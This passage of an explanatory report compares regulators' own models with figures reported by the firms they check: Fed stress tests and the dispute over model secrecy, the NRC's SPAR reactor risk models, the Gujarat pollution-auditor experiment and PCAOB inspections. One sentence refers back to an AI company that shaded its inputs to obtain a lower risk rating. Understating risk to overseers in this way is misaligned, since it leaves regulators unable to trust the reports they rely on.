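Similar totals are limited evidence that the Fed and the banks agree, because one bank's figure could be $5 billion below the Fed's and another's $5 billion above it without changing the total. The current accounting standard makes banks provide for losses over the whole life of a loan, whereas the Fed's test provides for losses over the next four quarters. The Fed and the banks could therefore arrive at similar provisions while disagreeing about how many borrowers will default.

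If a bank projects $8 billion of losses where the Fed projects $10 billion, the bank may be deliberately understating its losses, or it may know something about its borrowers that the Fed's models leave out. The Fed avoids tailoring its models to individual banks so that it treats all banks alike. Actual losses probably won't settle the question, because the scenario will probably never happen. If banks short of capital regularly projected lower losses than the Fed, that would be stronger evidence of understatement, as with banks' ratings of shared loans, although the Fed might also be overestimating losses on the kinds of lending those banks do.

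A gap between the Fed's stress test results and a bank's own can be useful even if it doesn't show which is right, because it gives examiners something to ask about. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wants examiners and banks to discuss what their separate tests find and sees "tremendous value in comparing notes".

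### The dispute over secrecy

Until 2018, the Fed described its models only in broad terms. From 2019, it disclosed some equations, the most important variables, and the losses its models projected for hypothetical loan portfolios, but a bank still couldn't calculate its own result in advance.

Banks complain that the process is unfair. The models determine how much capital a bank must legally hold, yet banks could not see them in full or comment on them before they took effect. Bowman agreed, and also criticised "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Banks also complain that the process makes planning difficult. If a bank's requirement changes from year to year for reasons it can't work out, it has to hold spare capital in case of a bad result or risk an expensive change of plans.

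Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that little is known about how accurate supervisors' models are, because outsiders can't test them. Using data from the 2008 crisis, he shows how inaccurate models could misdirect banks' money. The Fed acknowledges that its models rely on historical relationships and on the limited data in banks' reports.

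Even with better loss models, the test results would still depend on the scenario. Interest rates fall in the 2026 scenario, which raises the value of many bonds that banks already hold. A bank with a lot of long-term bonds benefits from this but would lose money in a crisis where rates rose.

The argument for keeping the Fed's stress test models secret is that banks would exploit errors in the models before anyone corrected them. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that banks with full knowledge of the models would "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". A bank could take such risks while reporting every loan accurately.

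### When secrecy helps and when it backfires

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) models this dispute mathematically. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from that choice only if the asset would perform well enough. If the regulator's estimate is too low to pass the test, the bank has to switch to the safe asset and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

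Under secrecy, the bank doesn't know whether the asset will pass. It invests only if

*p* × *u* − (1 − *p*) × *c* ≥ 0,

where *p* is the chance of passing, *u* is the bank's profit if it passes and *c* is the cost of failing. Better assets are more likely to pass, so a bank that fears failure avoids the worst ones. If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows the outcome in advance. It then buys any asset that will pass, including those it knows to be bad.

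In a simplified example with invented numbers, a bank comes across bad, fair and good loans equally often and earns $5 million on any loan that passes the test. A bad loan costs society $6 million, a fair one is worth $6 million to society and a good one is worth $10 million. Under a strict test, 30 percent of bad loans, 60 percent of fair loans and 90 percent of good loans pass. Under an easier test, 50, 80 and 95 percent pass.

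| Test | Bank's cost of failing | Loans the bank makes | Average value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, published | Any | Every loan that will pass | $3.6 million |
| Strict, secret | $4 million | Fair and good | $4.2 million |
| Strict, secret | $10 million | Good only | $3.0 million |
| Easier, published | Any | Every loan that will pass | $3.8 million |
| Easier, secret | $10 million | Fair and good | $4.8 million |

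With a failure cost of $4 million, the bank expects to lose $1.3 million on a bad loan under the strict secret test, so it doesn't make one. With a failure cost of $10 million, it gives up fair loans as well, and society would be better off if the regulator published the model. But if the regulator keeps the model secret and makes the test easier, the bank makes fair loans again and still avoids bad ones, which is the best result in the table. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that full secrecy always beats full publication if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

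The proof assumes that the regulator can adjust the pass mark to suit the bank, so it doesn't settle whether the Fed should publish its models. In the example, a second bank with a failure cost of only $4 million would start making bad loans under the easier test. Leitner and Williams find that publishing the model is better than keeping it secret when banks differ enough and all face the same pass mark. The Fed tests American Express and Goldman Sachs with the same models and the same minimum ratios, so this exception could well apply.

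Partial disclosure can work better than full secrecy. The regulator might announce only which assets its model rates very highly. Banks would then be warier of other assets, though they would buy too much of the ones it announced. Leitner and Williams's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023) finds that some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls aren't very harmful.

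*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a Duke University blog post, warns that even limited disclosure could lead banks to copy the Fed's sample portfolios. Banks would prefer assets whose treatment in the tests they could predict, and if many banks bought the same ones, a single shock would hurt them all at once.

The theory takes the accuracy of the regulator's model as given, so it leaves out Kupiec's main reason for publication, that outsiders could find mistakes. It also doesn't measure how much gaming or lost lending would occur in practice.

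### The lawsuit and the new rules

On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models and try to make the results less volatile. Bank groups sued that month anyway. They represented firms such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and wanted more transparency and a say in the rules (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese-language news report). Hintze (2026) credits the lawsuit with prompting the Fed's later proposals. Bowman similarly said that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

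In April 2025, the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. On October 24, it issued two more proposals, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarised. One covered the scenarios for 2026. The other invited comment on the models and included their equations, coefficients and assumptions, and the reasons for choosing them over alternatives. The Fed would publish this documentation every year, invite comment on each new scenario and answer substantive comments before making any major change to a model.

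The first practical effect was the Fed's decision in February 2026 to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that took account of the comments. Bowman said this would give the Fed a chance to correct any deficiencies. The Fed still ran the 2026 test, but the results did not affect how much capital any bank had to hold.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor who previously held Bowman's post, voted against the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) said he had opposed putting the models through public comment because it would make the tests stagnate, and that they were already stagnating. He wanted the Fed to use the 2026 results, which reflected the banks' most recent risks.

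The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They largely follow the 2025 proposals. According to the Brazilian report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* (TNOnline), the Fed will start averaging results in 2028 and expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, with little effect on their overall level. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, which makes the test harder to prepare for.

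Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. Each year the Fed replaces one of the two results in the average, and each counts for half. If a bank's results vary randomly around a steady level, this makes the typical yearly change half as large. But averaging also delays the response to a real change. If a bank takes on more risk and its result rises from 3 to 5 percent, its buffer rises only to 4 percent in the first year.

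Barr cast the only vote against the final rules. He said they would significantly weaken the test and leave the Fed relying on an exercise without credibility. He had earlier favoured higher minimum capital requirements alongside a test that didn't set capital, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital, and to use it instead to look for weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions. A test like that could change every year without warning, and banks would have less reason to game it. Supervisors would need another way to make a bank hold more capital when the test found a problem.

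The Fed expects comments from academics, analysts and banks to improve its models. But banks have good reason to point out where a model overestimates their losses, and very little reason to point out where it underestimates them. Academics could report the underestimates, but they don't have the banks' loan data and have much less money at stake. If the Fed mostly hears about overestimates, its loss estimates could drift downwards even if every correction it makes is right.

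## The US nuclear regulator's own reactor risk models

Every commercial reactor in the United States has two risk models, one maintained by the plant's owner and the other by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. When a safety system is found broken, both sides can estimate how much the fault raised the chance of an accident. The owner gains from a low estimate because a serious finding brings extra inspections. In some of the worst cases, the NRC's estimate was dozens or hundreds of times the owner's.

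### Core damage frequency

Both models are probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). A PRA combines the frequencies of initiating events, such as a loss of power from the grid, with the probabilities that safeguards fail. Engineers draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. For each safeguard they also draw a fault tree, which traces its failure to faults in parts such as pumps, valves and switches, and to operators' mistakes. For every path that ends with damage to the reactor core, they multiply the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along the path, then add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

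According to Lochbaum's *Atomic Speedometers* (2015), the NRC adopted a goal in the mid-1980s of keeping the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm the public. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island partly melted a core but had only very minor health effects. Fuller probabilistic risk assessments also estimate radioactive releases and injuries, but the NRC's models mostly stop at core damage.

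Here is a single path with made-up numbers. A plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two backup diesel generators, and the chance that both fail is 0.002. If they do, the crew has a few hours to restore power before the fuel overheats, and the chance that it fails is 0.1. The frequency of core damage by this path is

0.03 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.000006,

or 6 in a million per year. If each generator has a 3 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, both will fail only 0.09 percent of the time. The example uses 0.2 percent because one cause, such as contaminated fuel, can disable both generators.

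Suppose an inspector finds that one generator had been unable to start for a year. The plant was relying on the other, which had a 0.03 chance of failing. The frequency that year was 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 90 in a million, so the fault added 84 in a million.

The NRC gives each finding a colour according to the size of this increase. An increase below 1 in a million per year is green, 1 to 10 in a million is white, 10 to 100 in a million is yellow, and anything higher is red. The broken generator is therefore a yellow finding. But the owner may argue that its crew is well drilled and would fail to restore power only 1 percent of the time.

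| Core damage per million reactor-years | Crew fails 10% of the time | Crew fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators available | 6 | 0.6 |
| One generator out all year | 90 | 9 |
| Increase | 84 | 8.4 |
| Colour | Yellow | White |

Changing one input turns the yellow finding white. The owner could also argue that the generator failed only five weeks before the inspector found it, which would make the increase in risk about a tenth as large. Together, the two arguments reduce the increase to about 0.8 in a million, which is green. The owner could make both arguments honestly, since few crews have ever had to restore power in such an emergency.

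### The NRC's models and their uses

The NRC calls its models Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. They grew out of two sets of simple event trees from the early 1980s. By 2015 the agency had 75 models for 99 operating reactors, according to its *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*. The NRC's research office contracts with Idaho National Laboratory, a Department of Energy lab, to update the models and the software that runs them.

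All the models use the same layout, naming and basic data, so an analyst who knows one can work on another plant without learning a new system. The main users are senior reactor analysts, who must first qualify in risk assessment. They use the models to choose the colour of a finding and to help the NRC decide how to respond to an incident. The agency also uses the models to identify the events that came closest to a serious accident, review requests to change a plant's licence and check some of the performance figures that plants report.

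The NRC uses SPAR models mostly to rank problems by importance. If an owner wants to change its licence based on a risk calculation, its PRA has to meet a technical standard that SPAR models don't fully meet. Owners' models generally describe a plant's systems in more detail, though some SPAR models cover shared causes of failure and losses of grid power more thoroughly. Reviewers, including outside experts, examined two SPAR models around 2010 and called them "an appropriate tool to provide a check on the utility PRA", according to the NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013).

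Unlike the Federal Reserve, the NRC hasn't tried to hide its models from the companies it regulates. Plant staff use them too, and the NRC asks for the owner's view when a finding looks worse than green. Secrecy matters less for reactors because an owner can't easily rebuild one to exploit a mistake in the NRC's model.

The NRC has struggled to keep its models up to date. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2006) found that regional analysts were using versions with changes that nobody had fully documented. The NRC responded with a quality plan. It later aimed for 10 to 12 major updates a year, enough to update each of its 75 models every six to eight years. In fiscal 2015 it completed six because it lacked resources. At that rate, updating all 75 would take more than 12 years. That year it also made about 30 smaller updates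 for particular events and worked on refreshing the failure data in every model. Analysts still have to check that a model matches the plant's current state before they rely on it.

### Whether to use the owners' models instead

Every owner already has a PRA, so the NRC has had to explain why it pays for its own. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) traces the agency's answers. In 2003 the NRC affirmed that its SPAR models let it make independent assessments and, together with operating experience and technical reviews, gave it a sound basis for decisions. In 2007 it concluded that the owners' models were not ready for its use because they weren't standardised, didn't support independent oversight, and would have required the agency to maintain more than 70 of them.

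The annual cost of SPAR led the NRC to reconsider whether to keep it. Between January and July 2016, NRC staff compared keeping SPAR with running the owners' models and with accepting the owners' results. The industry preferred to supply results, but the NRC's steering committee told staff to stop considering that option because it would compromise the agency's independence.

Running the owners' models would have preserved more independence, since NRC analysts could have put in their own numbers. The committee dropped this option because the industry showed little interest and it didn't look cheaper. These were the staff's estimates:

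| | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain SPAR | $5.4 million | $4.5 million |
| Use owners' models | $6.5–16.9 million | $4.9–6.6 million |

The 2019 figure for SPAR works out to roughly $55,000 per reactor. Using the owners' models would have cost more at first because the NRC would have needed new software, more staff, and training. Owners used at least four software packages. The NRC would also have lost the ability to run the same study quickly across many plants.

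The estimates are rough. The NRC's reactor office never finished its analysis and hadn't consulted the research office about its method. The research office had earlier estimated that SPAR cost $3.0 million a year and that using owners' models would cost $3.2 million a year, after $7.9 million in transition costs. Owners were reluctant to share detailed costs, so the staff relied on public labour data. Both offices' estimates suggest that switching to owners' models would not have saved money. The Inspector General told the NRC to document its decision properly, with costs that others could verify.

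Pressure to use owners' models continued. In January 2017 one owner asked the NRC to judge a finding with the owner's PRA whenever it was more detailed than SPAR, had passed peer review and differed significantly from SPAR. Such a rule would remove the regulator's estimate when the two models disagree, which is when a second estimate matters most. If owners could choose when to invoke the rule, they would have little reason to do so when their own risk estimate was higher than the NRC's.

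### Gaps of 2 to nearly 800 times

Dave Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, compared the two sides' estimates for yellow and red findings since the NRC's current oversight system began in 2000. He expressed the results as car speeds, with the owner's speedometer always at 55 miles per hour and the NRC's radar gun showing something higher. Converted back into ratios, they were:

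| Violation | NRC's estimate as a multiple of the owner's |
|---|---|
| Oconee, standby shutdown facility | 2 |
| Indian Point 2, steam generator tube leak | 4.3 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling valve (high case) | 4.4 |
| Palo Verde, voids in emergency cooling pipes | 6.6 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, flooding | 6.9 |
| Fort Calhoun, trip contactor | 7.1 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, unit 1 | 13 |
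| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, unit 2 | 16 |
| Fort Calhoun, flooding | 38 |
| Monticello, flooding | 40 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling valve (low case) | 100 |
| Watts Bar, flooding | 779 |

In half of these comparisons, the NRC's estimate was more than ten times the owner's. A gap that large always changes the colour of a yellow finding, because the yellow band covers only a tenfold range. Lochbaum concluded that nobody should use either set of models for decisions until their results agree more closely.

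The NRC's figures would look high in his list even if neither side were biased, because he included only violations that the NRC rated yellow or red. Suppose a fault truly adds 5 in a million to the risk, which is white, and each side is equally likely to estimate a third of the true value, the true value or three times the true value. The fault enters the list only if the NRC estimates 15 in a million, which is yellow. The owner's estimate is then equally likely to be 1.7, 5 or 15 in a million, so the NRC's is nine times as high, three times as high or the same. Cases where the owner's estimate was higher would be missing from the list.

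This could explain why all 12 gaps point the same way, but ordinary errors don't explain their size. If one estimate is 779 times the other, at least one must be wrong by a factor of about 28 or more. There are also fewer than 12 separate cases, since Browns Ferry and the dropped stator each appear twice.

The two sides' estimates are much closer when nothing unusual is broken at a plant. According to the 2013 quality plan, for accidents that start inside the plant's own systems, about 80 percent of SPAR core damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the owners' figures. That is compatible with Lochbaum's results, because changing one input can have little effect on the total but a large effect on the estimate for a particular fault. Suppose the NRC's total core damage frequency for the plant in the earlier example is 20 in a million, including the 6 in a million from grid failures.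 If the owner assumes that the crew is ten times better at restoring power, the owner's total is 14.6 in a million, well within a factor of two of the NRC's, but its estimate for the broken generator is a tenth of the NRC's.

So Lochbaum goes too far when he dismisses the models altogether. The agreement on normal risk also needs some caution, because the NRC had benchmarked its models against the owners' PRAs and the comparison left out hazards such as external floods and earthquakes. Flooding accounts for three of the four largest gaps on Lochbaum's list.

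NRC staff told the Inspector General that the gaps come largely from different input assumptions and boundary conditions, such as how long a fault lasted, rather than from the structure of the models. Some people in the industry instead said SPAR was too conservative. The generator example shows that the staff's explanation is plausible, but not whose inputs were right. An owner that wanted a lower colour would also shade the inputs, as the AI company in the earlier example did with its five factors.

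Owners' estimates were close to the NRC's for normal risk but far lower when a finding could receive a bad colour rating. German banks' estimates showed a similar pattern when they were used to set the banks' capital requirements. Researchers could check the banks' estimates against thousands of actual defaults, but in the reactor comparison, the selection of cases alone could produce some of the pattern. Comparing the owners' and the NRC's estimates for every finding, including the green and white ones, would help to separate selection from understatement by owners.

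### How independent SPAR is

The NRC could make its own risk estimates in all these disputes, but they weren't fully independent. It relies on owners to report changes to a plant's equipment, and some of this reporting is voluntary. Its default failure rates are industry averages, which prevents an owner's optimism about its own pumps from skewing the estimates. But averages also make a well-maintained plant look riskier than it is and a badly maintained one look safer.

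The models also need success criteria, which specify how much equipment must work, and how soon, to prevent core damage. Dennis, Campbell and Helton, who all worked for the NRC, write in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* (2018) that SPAR's criteria are "largely based on" those in the industry's own PRAs. They add that plants that should behave alike sometimes have different criteria because their owners used different methods and assumptions.

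A wrong criterion can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose a reactor has two relief valves, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing to open. If one valve is enough to prevent damage, the safeguard fails 0.01 percent of the time. If the reactor needs both, the safeguard fails about 2 percent of the time, or 200 times as often. If the owner wrongly assumed that one valve was enough and the NRC copied the assumption, the two models would agree on a wrong estimate.

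The NRC has therefore calculated some of these criteria itself, by simulating how heat and water would behave in a reactor during an accident. It published results for the Surry and Peach Bottom plants in 2011 and for Byron in 2016, and planned to apply the Byron results to similar plants. Dennis and colleagues set out further calculations for a common type of boiling-water reactor, to find out, for example, how many valves must open when the high-pressure pumps are weak and whether cooling would continue after the containment building failed.

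Fire models depend even more on the industry. For the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC extracted its fire model from the owner's and combined many similar fire scenarios to make it easier to use. A model borrowed this way will also lack any fire scenario that the owner overlooked. By 2015, only 22 of the 75 SPAR models included fires and external hazards, and 18 of those drew on earlier plant examinations and other readily available information. Internal fires contribute significantly to the core damage frequency of US reactors, so this is a large gap in the NRC's independence.

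### Fewer inspections from 2026

Somebody has to find a fault, such as a broken generator, before an analyst can use a SPAR model to estimate its risk, and the NRC now spends much less time looking for faults. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, Michael King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, proposed a 38 percent cut in the hours that inspectors spend on routine checks. The commissioners approved his plan on March 25, 2026.

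The plan cuts annual inspections at a typical site from just over 2,000 hours to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). That reduction includes changes from 2025 and cuts to security inspections, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that security inspections fall by about half. Each site keeps at least two resident inspectors. The NRC was acting under a 2024 law on nuclear licensing and oversight and a 2025 order from President Trump directing it to reduce unnecessary burdens.

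King argues for the cut by citing 25 years of better performance. Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 percent, and emergency reactor shutdowns by roughly half, despite a slight recent rise. Inspectors averaged about 70 percent fewer findings worse than green per year after 2015 than in the previous 15 years, while inspection hours fell by only 7 percent.

The shutdown figures are the strongest part of this evidence, because a shutdown happens whether or not an inspector is present. The number of serious findings depends partly on how hard inspectors look and partly on the NRC's risk estimates. King attributes much of the fall in serious findings to plant improvements that made a given equipment failure less dangerous, and some of it to changed security thresholds. He also chose many of the cuts from procedures that had turned up few problems, so inspectors may miss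 far less than 38 percent of the serious faults they would otherwise have found.

Critics doubt that plant owners would find the faults that the NRC finds. An NRC employee said, "We have found stuff the plants did not find", and described some of it as significant (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the plan with the self-inspections that overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima accident in Japan.

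Some of the changes affect the information the NRC needs for its own estimates. The agency will merge its flood-protection inspection into checks of weather protection and equipment, although flooding produced some of the largest disagreements over risk. It will also drop the inspection that verified the performance figures plants report, and move parts of it into other procedures. King says that inspection led to very few violations. An engineering team inspection that would have happened every year will now happen every three years, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memo setting out the commissioners' decision.

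The plan gives inspectors a new optional task of examining how a plant keeps its PRA up to date. An NRC inspection procedure already includes verifying that a plant's risk assessments rest on an appropriate model that matches the actual plant. Such checks audit the company's estimate but don't produce another one.

The commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a problem as more than minor. The NRC (2026) expects this to reduce the number of findings of very low safety significance. Owners must still fix the faults. A staff member formally disagreed with the new screening process, but the NRC hasn't published the objection or its response.

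The decision covers inspections and screening but doesn't mention SPAR. The NRC's *Operating Reactors Sub-Arena* page still listed the models among the agency's ongoing activities in February 2026. Even with the models unchanged, NRC analysts will use them less often if inspectors bring the analysts fewer faults.

The NRC may also be short of analysts. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that the agency received a yellow rating for its numbers of fully qualified inspectors, examiners and senior reactor analysts. He blames the 2025 government shutdown and expects a recovery. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Those figures cover the whole agency, though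 Crowell said many who left were senior experts. The White House has proposed cutting another 196 full-time positions in fiscal 2027.

Owners' risk calculations may become more important. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, in July 2026 the NRC proposed licensing rules that would, among many other changes, make more use of risk-based alternatives to fixed requirements. An owner that chose one would need a risk estimate to support it, and the NRC would need people able to challenge that estimate.

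In a September 18 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. The commissioners have ordered an assessment of the cumulative effects within two years of the final rules, and they say staff could adjust the inspection programme again if safety performance declines significantly. Some declines would be harder to see than a rise in emergency shutdowns. For example, a backup generator that won't start can go unnoticed until someone tests it or the grid fails.

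## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the checking of private auditors

The Federal Reserve and the NRC both check companies' figures against models of their own. A regulator can do this more cheaply by leaving the measuring to private auditors and testing the auditors. But the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else next time. Auditors may therefore lose clients by reporting bad news and attract new ones by being known for leniency.

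Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a way around this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. The audited party hired the auditor directly in every auditing market they knew of. They also cite work by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

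### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections weren't enough and ordered the plants with the most potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the board.

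Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the scheme had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around $800. But plants reported paying about $480 per audit on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

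The board thought the audit reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so its reviews of them were mostly a formality. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to end the audits, arguing that the board didn't follow them up.

### The new rules

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on an experiment covering 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before.

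Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these checks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.

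In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers scored auditors on the average gap between their readings and the back-checks. The more accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Repeating a fifth of the readings can be enough to expose an auditor who habitually makes them up. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants, and each plant has an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check, there is only an 11 percent chance that none of the ten is checked. An auditor who invents readings at a single plant has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a back-check.

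### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit, and placed 73 percent in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent above the limit.

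Some plants polluted much less than their auditors had reported. An auditor could save money by skipping the measurements and reporting a figure slightly below the limit for every plant, which would attract less attention than reporting almost no pollution.

These are the approximate results for all the pollutants together:

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
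| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29% | 5% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when a back-check would happen, so some of the gap between the two readings could come from plants that ran their filters only on audit days. This can't explain much of the gap, because plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates and had a far smaller gap. A temporary clean-up also wouldn't put so many plants just inside the limit.

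Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people either.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. To isolate the effect of the audits, they left out plants that had also received extra inspections in a separate experiment. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, and air pollution showed no clear change.

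One of the water pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste. Among plants that did not send their wastewater elsewhere for treatment, its standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, while the legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the limit.

However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because accurate audits exposed them to much harsher penalties than other plants. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent above the limit.

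A few extremely dirty plants weigh heavily in the average, so the overall effect shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1 percent of readings. They argue that those readings were genuine, since the plants had bad records and their other samples were also high. They tentatively estimate that the reform had costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, but the costs include only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

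### Which part did the work

Every plant under the new rules got an assigned auditor, central payment and back-checks together, so comparing the two groups shows only the effect of the whole package. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also expected some parts to fail on their own. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee without taking the measurements, or accept a bribe from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from being known as lenient, which would work against the back-checks.

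The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, while reported pollution under the old rules stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers had also just shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, and learning that their readings were being checked may have mattered as much as the money.

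Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks by themselves made reporting more accurate. When the researchers began back-checking plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked started reporting more accurately for those plants too. Still, a regulator that copied the back-checks but let companies keep choosing their auditors might not get Gujarat's results.

The experiment tested the new rules for only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors, and that someone would then have to check the back-checkers too.

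### Inspecting the auditors of American companies

American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left that arrangement in place and set up a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

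There is a practical case for leaving companies with the same auditor for several years, because a new auditor needs time to learn a large company's books and random reassignment every year would be wasteful. Large audit firms also have valuable reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept both points but think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and firms with fewer than 100 public clients at least every three years. In one round it reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to its *Confidence in the Capital Markets*. Its inspectors mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. In 2025 they inspected 64 Deloitte audits and found that the firm lacked enough evidence in three. Such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's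 accounts were materially wrong (PCAOB, 2026).

In the Gujarat back-checks, engineering colleges measured the pollution again, whereas a PCAOB inspection examines how the auditor reached its conclusion. If a client has deceived an auditor whose files are thorough, the inspector might find nothing wrong.

The deficiency rate for the four largest firms, known as the Big Four, has both risen and fallen sharply. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the last from its *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

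| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with a serious deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

In 2025 the Big Four's individual rates ranged from 5 percent at Deloitte and Ernst & Young to 13 percent at KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent. The rate across all the firms the board inspected was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, much higher than the Big Four's.

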